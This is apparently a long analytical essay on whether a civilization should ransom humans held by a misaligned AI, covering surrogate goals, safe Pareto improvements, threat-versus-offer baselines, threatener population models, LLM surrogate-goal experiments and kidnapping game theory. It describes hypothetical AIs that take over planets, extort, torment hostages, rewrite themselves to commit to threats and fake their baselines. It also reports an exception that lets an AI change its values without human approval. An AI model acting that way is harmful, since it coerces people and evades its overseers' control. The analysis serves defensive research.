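Whether a policy-insensitive AI would switch to the harmless threat depends on why it is insensitive. An AI that captured humans before hearing of the payer can still learn about the surrogate goal when it makes contact and then choose its threat. An AI that knows the payer's policy but does not believe it may not believe in the surrogate goal either. An AI that makes threats out of habit may keep threatening people. An AI that rewrote itself to kill after a refusal cannot switch unless it allowed for this in the rewrite. DiGiovanni says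 surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

If the AI ignores the surrogate goal, the payer is no worse off as long as it responds to threats against the hostages as it did before. The payer could try to steer AIs towards the harmless threat by giving in less often when they threaten people. But *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* points out that a threatener might ignore the surrogate goal through incompetence. If that happened here, the payer would lose hostages it would otherwise have ransomed and gain nothing in return.

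### Agreements to limit the damage

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining that leaves no party worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who, instead of going to war over a territory, could hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

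The paper studies computer programs that bargain after reading each other's code. Each program has a default strategy and a rule for renegotiating bad outcomes. If the defaults lead to a bad outcome and both rules name the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Suppose the payer's default is to refuse and the AI's is to kill the hostages if refused, which leaves the AI at −5 and the payer at −100. Both would do better if the AI released the hostages unharmed, which would leave the AI at −4 and the payer at 0. Both would also do better if the payer paid the ransom, fixed here at 10. Under the paper's assumptions, each side can secure at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. For the payer, that outcome is paying the ransom, so it would lose no more than 10.

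Those assumptions are hard to meet, because each side must be able to read the other's program and neither may expect the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. An AI that refuses to look at the payer's policy, or is too far away to read it, will follow its default and kill the hostages. Agents may also demand more because they expect the agreement to soften any conflict. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so does not lead the other side to raise its demands.

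In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider players who can make joint binding commitments before a game begins. The players first choose symbolic moves, and their agreement translates these into real actions and payments. Every outcome must be at least as good for both players as the corresponding outcome of the original game. To keep the incentives the same, the agreement may only multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant. The players should then choose as they would have without the agreement.

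Applied to the hostage problem, these rules permit only a modest improvement:

| Choices | Without an agreement | With the best agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stays at home | AI 0, payer 0 | AI 0, payer 0 |
| The AI commits itself and the payer pays | AI +6, payer −10 | AI +6, payer −6 |
| The AI commits itself and the payer refuses | AI −5, payer −100 | AI −5, payer −60 |

In the second row, the payer hands over 6 and the AI saves the 4 it would have spent on taking hostages. The payer's losses must all shrink in the same proportion, so its loss in the last row can fall only to 60. If the agreement allows the players to destroy their own resources, nobody has to die, because the payer destroys resources worth 60 to it and the AI destroys 5 instead. A surrogate goal can do better because the payer's AI acts as if the spheres were terrible, while the civilization it serves does not mind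 them at all.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common in randomly generated games. But the AI would have to join such an agreement before taking hostages, which it could not do if it did not yet know the payer existed.

### Tests with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a real one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. The aim was for a model to give in to the second threat as often as it had originally given in to the first.

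Telling models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether someone is threatening to burn money, then translates any such threat into the corresponding ordinary one, and then responds to the translation in a new context, because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

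In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The experimenters had to adjust their prompts before they could test surrogate goals.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. The experiments tested only the target of the threat, but the hostages' survival would depend on whether the threatener accepted the substitute. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out such agreements.

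Safety rules could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He would allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

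## Whether the demand is a threat or an offer

The case for refusing assumes that the humans would be safe if the AI had no hope of a ransom. If they would have died anyway, the AI is offering to spare them in exchange for payment, and a policy of never paying removes its only reason to do so. The payer therefore needs to know the baseline, which is what would happen to the humans if no payer existed. A LessWrong post on blackmail observes that without a baseline, a stranger who doesn't blow up your car would count as giving you a present.

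### A test for threats

Soares gives a test in his comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where he assesses the simulators' offer of planets to an AI. He calls a proposal a "technical threat" if the proposer would have no reason to make it to someone sure to refuse, and the recipient would be better off if the proposer had never made it. He expects sane agents to ignore such threats.

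Ordinary sales meet the condition about the proposer, since a shopkeeper has no reason to quote prices to someone who will never buy. The condition about the recipient separates shopkeepers from kidnappers, because a customer loses nothing from the shop's existence, while a kidnapper's target would rather never have heard from the kidnapper.

The legal scholar Elhauge (2016) proposes a similar test in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*. The law sometimes condemns people who threaten lawful actions to get an agreement, and sometimes does not. Elhauge argues that such a threat is unlawfully coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened action would not have happened if nobody could have made a threat. Killing hostages is unlawful, but the payer can still ask whether the AI would have killed these people if it had had nobody to threaten.

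The philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguishes this kind of baseline, which he calls statistical, from a moral one based on what people have a right to. Suppose someone will pull a drowning man out of the water only for $10,000. This is an offer by the statistical test, since the man would otherwise drown, but a threat by the moral test if the rescuer has a duty to save him. An AI has no right to kill people for their matter, so its demand may well be a threat by the moral test. But the statistical baseline is more useful to a payer choosing a policy, because it helps predict how refusing will affect the humans.

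### Four baselines

An AI can make the same demand, 10 or the humans suffer, from four quite different starting points.

| What the AI would do if no payer existed | What the demand is | Refusal policy, if the AI responds to it | Refusal policy, if the AI ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the humans to use their matter | An offer | It kills them without offering to sell them | It makes the offer, then kills them |
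| Leave the humans alone | A threat | It leaves them alone | It makes the threat and may kill them |
| Kill humans it now keeps only in the hope of a ransom | An offer | It never keeps them alive | It keeps them until the payer refuses, then kills or sells them |
| Not create or torment anyone | A threat | It creates and torments nobody | Its victims suffer |

If the AI wants the humans' matter, the payer loses people worth 100 in the baseline, where the AI never approaches it. Paying 10 leaves the payer 90 better off than that. If the payer refuses, the humans die whether or not the AI knows the payer's policy, so the policy can only change whether the AI asks for payment.

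If the AI would otherwise have left the humans alone, their baseline loss is zero, and the demand can only make them worse off, by 10 if they pay or by up to 100 if they refuse. A refusal policy then protects them as long as the AI responds to it. If the AI ignores the policy, what they lose by refusing depends on whether it carries out its threats.

An AI that keeps humans only in the hope of a ransom would have killed them long before if it had no prospect of selling them. It is easy to mistake for an ordinary kidnapper because the humans are alive when the demand arrives and will die if the payer refuses. A reputation for refusing harms these people, since the better the AI predicts that the payer will refuse, the sooner it kills them. Soares thinks that AIs will have some incentive to save copies of their makers because some aliens will predictably buy them. He also expects many buyers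 to want humans for strange reasons of their own, so an AI that cannot sell to the payer may sell to someone worse.

An AI that creates or torments people in order to collect a ransom is making a threat. One LessWrong commenter compares an insurer, which does not cause the fires it covers, with a protection racket, which has to burn down a few houses or at least be able to. Refusing to pay prevents the suffering if the AI responds to policies, but otherwise it leaves the victims in torment that a payment might have ended. The AI can also create as many victims as it likes, while an AI that sells existing humans eventually runs out of them.

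The payer will often be unsure which of these AIs it is facing. Suppose all the AIs it might meet respond to its policy, each holds one group of humans, and a share b of them would kill their humans if no payer existed. If the payer always pays, it loses 10 each time. If it always refuses, the AIs behave as they would have without a payer, and it loses 100b on average. Refusing is therefore better only if b is below one in ten, so a payer may do badly by refusing even when the AIs respond to its policy. This calculation does not hold for AIs that can create new victims, and nobody seems to have published it.

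### When the AI ignores policies

The baseline matters less to a payer facing a single AI that doesn't respond to policies, because the payer loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, whatever the baseline is.

An AI that responds to payments but not to policies may not be making a threat in Soares's sense, which requires that the proposer would not make the demand if it knew the payer would refuse. An AI that makes demands out of habit does not meet this condition, because it would make the demand anyway. An AI that has never heard of the policy does meet it, because it would have had no reason to make the demand if it had known about the refusal.

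Another definition from the forums counts a demand as extortion if the target is better off when others know it won't give in, and as trade if the target is better off when others know it will. Suppose an AI makes and carries out threats whatever the humans' policy is, but would have left them alone if it weren't making threats. A target known to refuse loses 100 and one known to pay loses 10, so the definition counts the demand as trade, an even odder result. The label makes some sense, because the target that pays does gain by treating the demand as an offer. But if the AI made itself insensitive to policy because it expected payment, a reputation for refusing could have stopped it from doing so, and the demand is extortion again.

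### Mortgages and other profitable threats

A commenter on Samin's post about threats suggested asking whether carrying out a threat would leave the threatener worse off than never having made it. If not, the threatener is only promising to do what suits it best anyway. The commenter's example is a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. An owner who applies LDT by ignoring the bank will lose the house. Samin agreed and added that LDT agents pay their rent, because a landlord who evicts them can rent to someone else.

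An AI that wants the humans' matter is like the bank, because it would gain by doing what it says it will do. The AI in the standard example would lose 1 by killing the hostages, so it is making a threat.

The cost test is less clear for an AI that keeps humans only for ransom. Killing them after a refusal may free some resources, but the AI would have done better to kill them at the start, since it has already used resources to keep them. However, a shop that stocks goods nobody buys would also have done better never to open, and we don't usually think of its prices as threats. The effect on the payer is a better guide here.

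The cost test can also wrongly classify a threat as an offer. Another commenter imagined a crazy person who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone. He would gain by carrying out the threat, but his demand still feels like blackmail. By Soares's test, the answer depends on whether he would have blown up your car if he couldn't have asked for money.

Philosophers call a proposal that combines a threat with an offer a "throffer". In one example, a man offers a woman a handful of beans for her cow and says he will kill her if she declines. She would rather trade than die, but would much rather he had never come. Similarly, an AI that would have left its humans alone might offer to hand them over for 10 and threaten to kill them otherwise. If the payer values having the humans in its own territory at an extra 3, paying leaves it 7 worse off than if the AI had left them alone.

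A genuine offer can also have an outrageous price. Suppose the humans would otherwise die, the payer values saving them at 100, and the AI asks for 90. The payer gains 10 by accepting, even if the AI gives up only 1 by sparing them. The payer can haggle over the price or set a cap without treating the AI as a kidnapper.

### Offers that leave a refuser no worse off

Matolcsi tries to make sure that his proposal is not a threat to the AIs it is meant to influence. A simulated AI that refuses to cooperate still gets a server to run on, and he wants every AI to benefit from having been created. His reasons are partly moral, but he also does not want the bargain to count as a threat in decision theory. He would not simulate an AI that finds its whole existence miserable, partly because such an AI might see creating miserable copies as a threat and refuse to give in.

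Whether Matolcsi's proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what the AI values. An AI that wants paperclips loses nothing when someone simulates it, and it may gain ten planets. Soares had in mind an AI that cares about its own experiences, weighted by how many copies of it have them. If the simulators run many copies and give the uncooperative ones only a server, this AI might prefer that they had run none. Matolcsi answered that he was trying to deal with paperclip maximizers and never threatened to destroy any paperclips.

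Matolcsi's terms are tougher for an AI that cares only about its own survival. If it hands over power to a successor aligned with humans, he would guarantee its survival. If it merely leaves humanity safe and free on Earth, it gets a 50 percent chance of surviving, and if it harms people unnecessarily, at most 25 percent. He does not regard this as a threat, since he asks for little and offers something very good in return. A 25 percent chance of survival is a gain compared with never having existed, but an AI that has really taken over might have been sure of surviving if nobody had planned any simulations. Now it has to worry that someone will turn it off, which looks rather like a threat by Soares's test.

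A payer that meets an AI in space can avoid this problem more easily. It can offer resources in exchange for the humans' safety and leave the AI free to decline and carry on as before.

### Deterrence that looks like a threat

A payer that says it will retaliate if the AI kills its hostages is making a threat too. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) treats both threats and promises as ways to stop someone from acting (deterrence) or make them act (compellence). He also rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than the side that carries it out. The payer might therefore deter an AI with retaliation that hurts the payer more than the AI.

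A review of *Planecrash*, a long work of fiction by Yudkowsky and lintamande, notes that one side's deterrence may look like a threat to the other. A commenter illustrated this with a robber who will blow up a bank unless he gets the money and a bank that will blow itself up if anyone robs it. The commenter argued that decision theory cannot rely on the judgment that the robber is in the wrong, because it has to work for agents with any values. Otherwise, people would just call their own threats deterrence and everyone else's blackmail.

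Comparing each outcome with what the AI would have done if the payer did not exist partly resolves the problem. If the AI would have left the humans alone, a promise to retaliate for killing them only removes its chance of a ransom, which leaves it no worse off than without the payer. But if the AI would have used the humans' matter, the same promise makes it worse off, since it must either spare them for nothing or suffer the retaliation. From that AI's point of view, the payer is making a threat, and if the AI has a policy of ignoring threats, it will kill the humans. The payer would do better to offer it compensation.

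The two sides may disagree about the baseline, though. An AI that hoped for a ransom could compare its position with a world where the payer exists but never promised to retaliate, and conclude that the promise left it 10 worse off. Air University's *Book Review* of a work on threats in nature and international relations describes a similar misunderstanding. A rattlesnake rattles to keep a hiker away, but the hiker thinks he is just out for a walk and sees the snake as the aggressor.

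Another reply to the review was that each side only needs to stop the other from getting more than its fair share. But a fair share also depends on a baseline. One commenter imagined a silk merchant who meets several highwaymen in turn, each of whom can burn the silk if he and the merchant fail to agree. If the merchant treats an equal split of his remaining silk as fair each time, he has an eighth of the original amount left after the third highwayman.

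### False and altered baselines

If payers buy humans only from AIs that would otherwise have killed them, every AI has a reason to say that it would have. It can claim that it was about to take the Earth apart for material. Or it can blame somebody else. For example, it might say that a rival's factories will soon boil the oceans, and charge for protection.

The payer could check what the AI has done where it had no prospect of payment. If it has left life on other planets alone, it would probably have left the humans alone too. But an AI that expected the payer to look could destroy that life to support its claim that it would have killed the humans anyway. Even killing some of the humans would be ambiguous evidence. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that a threatener may carry out part of a threat to show commitment, and deaths from such a demonstration could look much like the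 first deaths from industrial growth.

An AI could also arrange things so that it really would do the harm even if no one could pay. One LessWrong commenter recalled that nineteenth-century railway companies deliberately put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that people would buy second-class tickets. Another pointed out that if people reject threats and accept offers, agents have an incentive to become sadistic so that their threats look like offers. An AI that came to enjoy killing humans would kill them even if no payer existed, so it could offer to spare them in return for payment.

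An AI could lose little by making this change. It gives up so little by sparing humans that, if it has only a slight preference for leaving the Earth alone, it might need only a small change of plan to start mining it. Suppose the AI loses 1 by making the change, whatever happens next, and receives 10 from a payer that accepts the new baseline. The AI then profits on average if the payer has less than a 90 percent chance of seeing through the change. By comparison, a 55 percent chance of exposure was enough to deter an AI from rewriting itself to take hostages.

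Under Samin's rule about boulders that somebody made, the payer would return to the baseline from before the change. The commenter who worried about sadism similarly said that the agent would not have changed itself unless it had expected others to respond.

But such a motive may be hard to find. Another LessWrong post describes a photographer who catches an adulterous couple on film and sells them the pictures. He may have been photographing something else, or he may hang around places where such couples meet. Or he may have no plan, but photographers who work elsewhere quit because they can't make a living, so only the ones like him are left. Payments might select AIs in the same way. No AI would have altered its baseline, but those whose plans happened to endanger humans would grow richer than those that left humans alone. The payer could correct for this by paying the harmless AIs as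 much, but it would then be spending resources on humans who were never in danger.

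## How many new threateners a payment would attract

A policy of paying can tempt AIs to take hostages when they would otherwise have left humans alone. If there are many such AIs, a payer that meant to ransom a few groups of hostages may end up ransoming hundreds. Nobody seems to have published a model of this for hostage-holding AIs, so the one below is a reconstruction. It uses the figures from the standard example, in which the hostages are worth 100 and the ransom is 10.

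### A population of threateners

Suppose ten policy-insensitive threateners each take a group of hostages whatever the payer does. Another M AIs are policy-sensitive, and each takes a group only if the payer's policy is to pay. They might have heard about an earlier ransom, or they might simply predict the policy. A payer that always refuses loses the first ten groups, worth 1,000 in all. A payer that always pays hands over 10 to each of 10 + M threateners. Paying is cheaper when

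10 × (10 + M) < 1,000,

which means that M must be below 90, the same nine-in-ten break-even as before. With N insensitive threateners instead of ten, the limit is N(V/R − 1).

The limit is lower if some threateners cheat. Suppose one in five takes the ransom and kills its hostages anyway. The payer then loses an average of 30 per case, which is the ransom of 10 plus a one-in-five chance of losing 100, and the limit falls to about 23. The limit also falls if some threateners are bluffing. If half of the ten insensitive threateners release their hostages when the payer refuses, the payer loses only 500 by refusing.

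| | All ten kill if the payer refuses | Half of the ten release if the payer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Every threatener keeps its promise after payment** | Paying is better if M is below 90 | Below 40 |
| **One in five kills after payment** | Below 23 | Below 7 |

Mistakes by the policy-sensitive AIs have the opposite effect. At the 95 percent accuracy used earlier, a refuser loses an average of 5 to each of these AIs and a payer loses 9.5, so paying is better until M reaches 200. If their accuracy is below about 91 percent, paying is better no matter how many of them there are.

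### Sorting threateners before paying

A payer that can tell some of the threateners apart can do better than one that treats them all alike. Suppose it recognises and pays 80 percent of the policy-insensitive ones, but also mistakes a share e of the policy-sensitive ones for insensitive ones and pays those too. A policy-sensitive AI then has a chance e of getting a ransom, so it won't make a threat as long as e is below 5/11, the same bound as for paying at random.

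The payer then faces only the original ten threateners. It pays eight of them, which costs 80, and loses the hostages held by the other two, which are worth 200. The total is 280, whatever M is. Paying at random 45 percent of the time would cost 595, and refusing everyone would cost 1,000. Always paying is cheaper than sorting only if M is below 18.

As with the origin test, the payer does not need to be nearly certain before it pays. With a more lenient test, it recognises more of the insensitive threateners and saves more hostages, so the best test keeps e only a little below 5/11.

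If e exceeds the bound, though, the total cost rises sharply. When e is one half, all M of the policy-sensitive AIs expect a profit and take hostages. The payer ransoms half of their hostage groups and loses the rest, at an average cost of 55 per group. Fourteen new threateners are enough to make sorting worse than refusing everyone, and 90 would bring the total cost to 5,230. A payer that is unsure of its error rate needs a wide margin, especially if AIs are learning to imitate the insensitive ones. The AIs also act on their own estimates of e, so an accurate test will not deter them if they believe it is lax.

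### Hostages that cost almost nothing

In the model, each threatener can hold only one group of hostages. But an AI that has scanned people's brains could run as many copies of them as it liked and make 90 demands on its own, so the payer could infer very little about the number of demands from the number of threateners.

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if three conditions hold. The threatener must gain more from a successful threat than it would lose by carrying the threat out. The target's loss from paying must be smaller than the further loss it risks by refusing. Carrying out the threat must also harm the target more than it harms the threatener.

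| | Standard example | Taking hostages costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain ÷ threatener's loss | 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 |
| Cost of paying ÷ further loss from refusing | 10 ÷ 90 = 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Harm to target ÷ cost to threatener | 100 ÷ 5 = 20 | 100 |

The standard example meets all three conditions, although the threatener's gain is only slightly larger than its possible loss. Hostages that take no resources to create widen that margin. Baumann adds that a bigger threat usually takes more resources to carry out, so a threatener might not choose the biggest one it could make. Copying also weakens this restraint, since an AI might need hardly more resources to make and delete a thousand copies than one.

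The payer's exposure depends on how it values copies of people. If it sees no value in a second identical copy of a person, an AI gains nothing by threatening one. A payer that counts every copy as a separate person could announce that it will ransom each original once and never pay for copies that an AI made after learning of the payer. AIs that respond to policies would then have no reason to make such copies. But the payer might not be able to tell old copies from new ones, and an AI that ignored the announcement would still hold the copies it made.

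### Demands that grow with the payer's concern

So far the ransom has stayed at 10, however much the payer values the hostages. An AI that knew the payer valued them at 100 would have a strong reason to ask for more. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models a similar choice, in which a criminal attacks two groups of organizations, such as hospitals and universities, and demands the same ransom from every victim. A victim pays if the ransom is no higher than the value of the data it would otherwise lose. The criminal's best demand equals this loss for one of the two groups, so victims in that group gain nothing by paying.

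In the hostage model, the limit on M shrinks quickly as the demand rises:

| Ransom | Paying is better if M is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 |

A higher ransom probably also increases M, because it makes hostage-taking worthwhile for AIs that would have to give up more to do it. A payer known to value humans highly could therefore have a weaker case for paying than one that seems to care only a little, unless it can stick to a limit on how much it pays.

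Generous civilizations can also raise the price for others. Suppose five civilizations value a group of hostages at 40 and five value it at 100, and an AI that can't tell them apart makes the same demand of all ten. Asking for 40 would bring in 400, since all ten would pay. Asking for 100 would bring in 500 from the five that care most, so the AI asks for 100. The other five refuse and lose hostages they would have ransomed for 40.

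### Threats worse than death

An AI could threaten to torment its hostages, which the payer might consider far worse than killing them. If the payer would lose 1,000 per group instead of 100 and the ransom stayed at 10, paying would be worthwhile with up to 990 new threateners. If the ransom also rose tenfold, the limit would return to 90, but ten times as much would be at stake.

Cheating matters more here than the size of the ransom. If one paid threatener in five torments its victims anyway, a policy of paying leads to the torment of (10 + M)/5 groups, compared with ten under a policy of refusing. Paying produces more victims once M is above 40, so at this rate of cheating the limit on M cannot exceed 40, however terrible the threat is.

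Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how groups with different values might share the future, argues that bad things may take far fewer resources to create than good things of equal weight. If so, carrying out threats with a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the future's value. Greenblatt guessed in a forum exchange that the worst use of computing power is perhaps five times as bad as the best use is good. If he is right, using a sixth of all resources to carry out the worst threats would cancel out the good done with the other five-sixths. Forethought also points out that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

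### Several payers

If several civilizations are willing to pay, each may attract threats against the others. *Ransomware attacks as n-person prisoner’s dilemmas*, a post by von Csefalvay, describes how every victim can follow its own best strategy and leave the group worse off.

The hostage model can produce the same result. Suppose there are ten civilizations, and one insensitive threatener takes hostages from each of them. The policy-sensitive AIs cannot see which civilizations pay, but they know how many do. Their costs differ, so each additional payer makes hostage-taking profitable for 20 more of them, and these spread their demands evenly across all ten civilizations. One civilization's losses are then as follows:

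| | It pays | It refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **None of the other nine pays** | 30 | 100 |
| **All of the other nine pay** | 210 | 1,900 |

Each civilization does better by paying, whatever the others do. But each loses 210 if all ten pay, and only 100 if all ten refuse. A payer that calculates M only from the threats against itself will count two new threateners when its decision has attracted 20.

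If the AIs can see who pays, however, all 20 new threateners go to the civilization that attracted them. That civilization loses 210 if it pays and 100 if it refuses, so it refuses out of self-interest. Secrecy about ransoms could therefore be harmful, because it lets each payer shift most of the losses onto its neighbours.

Even when a threatener can see each civilization's policy, one civilization's willingness to pay can affect whether others are threatened. In the game that Laszka and colleagues analyse, the criminal attacks nobody unless it expects the ransoms to exceed all its costs, including the fixed cost of developing the ransomware. Suppose an AI must likewise spend 30 on preparations before it can take any hostages, and then earns 6 from each civilization that pays. Five payers would only cover the 30, but a sixth would make hostage-taking profitable, and the AI would then take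 hostages from all six. One group's refusal can also redirect attacks to another. If only one of the two groups in the ransomware game would pay the demand, the criminal puts all its effort into attacking that group.

Civilizations could agree on a common policy, but each would be tempted to leave the work to others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, because all potential victims benefit when threats become less attractive. Baumann expects the most vulnerable to contribute the most.

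When several civilizations care about the same hostages, an AI might demand a share of the ransom from each. Each civilization can then hope the others will pay enough. Paying is also riskier, because the AI may kill the hostages anyway if another civilization refuses. Baumann thinks splitting a target this way might make extortion harder, but he is not confident. If the civilizations do not act together to punish the AI, it could threaten them one at a time.

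Conversely, many threateners can compete for one payer's money by making larger and larger threats. The payer could not satisfy all of them, so some would probably carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that this competition would work well for the threateners, because as giving in becomes more expensive, the payer has more reason to refuse everyone.

### What writers believe about the real mix

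Nobody has measured M or the number of policy-insensitive threateners, and writers on extortion among advanced civilizations mostly offer intuitions. Those who expect payments to attract many threats often mention the danegeld, the tribute that British and French rulers paid to keep Vikings away. According to Practical Ethics (2011), an Oxford blog, the Vikings grew stronger and asked for more after each payment. In a discussion of whether a future AI might extort people living today, one forum commenter used the comparison to argue for ignoring every threat one can imagine. The commenter expected the agents most prone to extortion to be a minority in the universe, and thought giving in to them would encourage others to start.

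If few agents would make threats regardless and many would follow their example, N is small and M is large, which favours refusing. But the commenter also suggested that advanced civilizations may share a norm against extortion because it wastes resources. Such a norm would keep many agents from threatening even a known payer, so M would also be small and the danegeld comparison would be much weaker.

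Andrew Critch's idea of "acausal normalcy" raises the same difficulty. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, quotes Critch's argument that civilizations out of contact with each other would mostly not bargain in pairs. Each would try to work out what a whole society of distant civilizations values and tolerates, and might help enforce its norms by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch thinks these norms probably include respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's territory. Holding another civilization's people for ransom would presumably break this norm. If the society also objected to paying ransoms, a payer might lose trading partners as well as the ransom. However, Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

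Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and do not worry about acausal extortion. Their lack of worry is weak evidence about M, because much of it rests on the belief that humans cannot model a distant AI well enough for it to gain anything by threatening them. A civilization with its own superintelligence could model the AI that well. One commenter on the post accepted the argument about humans but was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed".

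Greenblatt is more optimistic about advanced agents. In the exchange where he compared the best and worst uses of computing power, he said that threats and commitment races probably destroy less value than acausal trade creates, partly because carrying out a threat wastes resources. He thought extortion was unlikely to take more than 5 percent of usable resources, and he guessed that trade adds about 10 percent to the value of our universe. He said he was wildly uncertain about both figures. The other participant was less hopeful about commitment races and feared that misaligned AIs would compete to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere.

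We could not infer M even from an accurate figure for extorted resources. In a universe where everyone refuses, extorters get nothing, but thousands of AIs might begin making threats if somebody started to pay. M is a count of threats that have not happened, so a low rate of extortion could mean either that few agents are inclined to extort or that refusal deters those who are.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are more worried than Greenblatt. They believe that agents deliberately causing great suffering is among the largest risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. This is a judgement about expected harm, so it could be correct even if such threats are rare, provided they are bad enough. It gives a payer a strong reason to care about M, but it is not an estimate of M.

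People also disagree about how many threateners are truly insensitive. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents as unresponsive as rocks have no power in acausal trade, because they are either stupid or created by cleverer agents, whom others should deal with instead. The argument is weaker for an AI that has conquered a planet, since its power over the hostages does not depend on acausal trade.

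Clever agents may also choose to be unresponsive, like the AI that rewrites its own code. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* adds that if a negotiating program changes its demands when they clash with the other side's, the other side has an incentive to demand more. In the population model, a policy-sensitive AI joins the ten insensitive ones if it commits to threatening regardless of the payer's policy. With ten insensitive and 90 policy-sensitive AIs, paying and refusing each cost 1,000. If one of the 90 becomes insensitive, refusing costs 1,100 and paying still costs 1,000.

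Better estimates may not come for a long time. Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as open questions which game-theoretic models best suit threats and how well they would predict the behaviour of advanced AI. Forethought calls public writing on threats "very limited" and says that researchers hesitate to publish because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

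A payer that doesn't know M should compare its average estimate of M with the limit of 90. A small chance of a very large M can dominate that average. For example, a 1 percent chance that paying would attract 10,000 threateners adds 100 to the estimate, which alone exceeds the limit. Refusing everyone results in a loss of 1,000 regardless of M. Sorting results in a loss of 280, also regardless of M, but only while the payer's error rate stays below the bound.

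## What kidnapping and ransomware show about paying and refusing

Governments have argued for decades about whether to pay kidnappers, and researchers have counted how many people kidnappers took and how many came home. Kidnappers differ from a hostage-holding AI in many ways, but past kidnappings are a record of what threateners do when some targets pay and others refuse.

### Models of kidnapping

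*A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) describes a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends it. The kidnapper demands a ransom D and the family offers C, which may be less. A low offer may make him lose his temper and kill the hostage. The probability of this is a(1 − C/D), where a is this probability when the family offers nothing. If he keeps his temper, he decides whether to accept the offer or kill the hostage. Police then catch him with probability q. If they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

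A calm kidnapper never kills in Selten's game, because killing earns him nothing and the punishment for it is at least as severe. His threat works only because he may not stay calm. He does best to demand the most that the family will pay in full, which is

D = aW / ((1 + a)(1 − q)),

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies. With W = 100 and no police, he demands 10 if a is one in nine. A payer in the standard example that could not commit itself to refusing would therefore pay 10 even if it thought the AI was probably bluffing and had only an 11 percent chance of killing the hostages.

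In this game, police make kidnapping less profitable, but they also make families more willing to pay, because a family that might recover the ransom can afford a larger one. If W is 100 and a is one half, the kidnapper's best demand rises from 33 without police to 44 when police catch one kidnapper in four. If being caught is as bad for the kidnapper as losing 100, he gives up kidnapping once police catch more than one in three. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether he killed the hostage. Raising that chance only for kidnappers who kill also deters kidnapping, without making families more willing to pay. But if kidnappers were more likely to be caught after releasing a hostage, perhaps because the hostage could identify them, even a calm kidnapper might kill the hostage.

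The family in Selten's model decides what to offer after the kidnapping and cannot commit itself beforehand. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) asks when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate, given that it can also spend money to make hostage-takings fail. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) gives the usual deterrence argument for such a pledge. *Terrorism* (Sandler and Arce, 2007) replies that the argument depends on at least five unstated assumptions that seldom hold in practice, and that even the firmest governments have broken their pledges under the right circumstances.

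A valuable enough hostage can create those circumstances. Suppose a government that broke its pledge would lose 50 in reputation, on top of paying a ransom of 10. It will refuse to pay for hostages worth less than 60 to it, and pay for the rest. A kidnapper with the costs in the standard example will take only these valuable hostages if he can recognise them. If he can't, he will still take hostages if he thinks more than 5/11 of them are worth over 60. The pledge also fails if kidnappers do not believe it, even if the government means it.

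Kidnappers may also want something besides the ransom, such as publicity. If publicity is worth 3 to a kidnapper whether or not he is paid, he needs only a 2/11 chance of payment to make hostage-taking worthwhile. If it is worth more than 5, he takes hostages even when he is certain that no one will pay.

### Kidnappings after concessions

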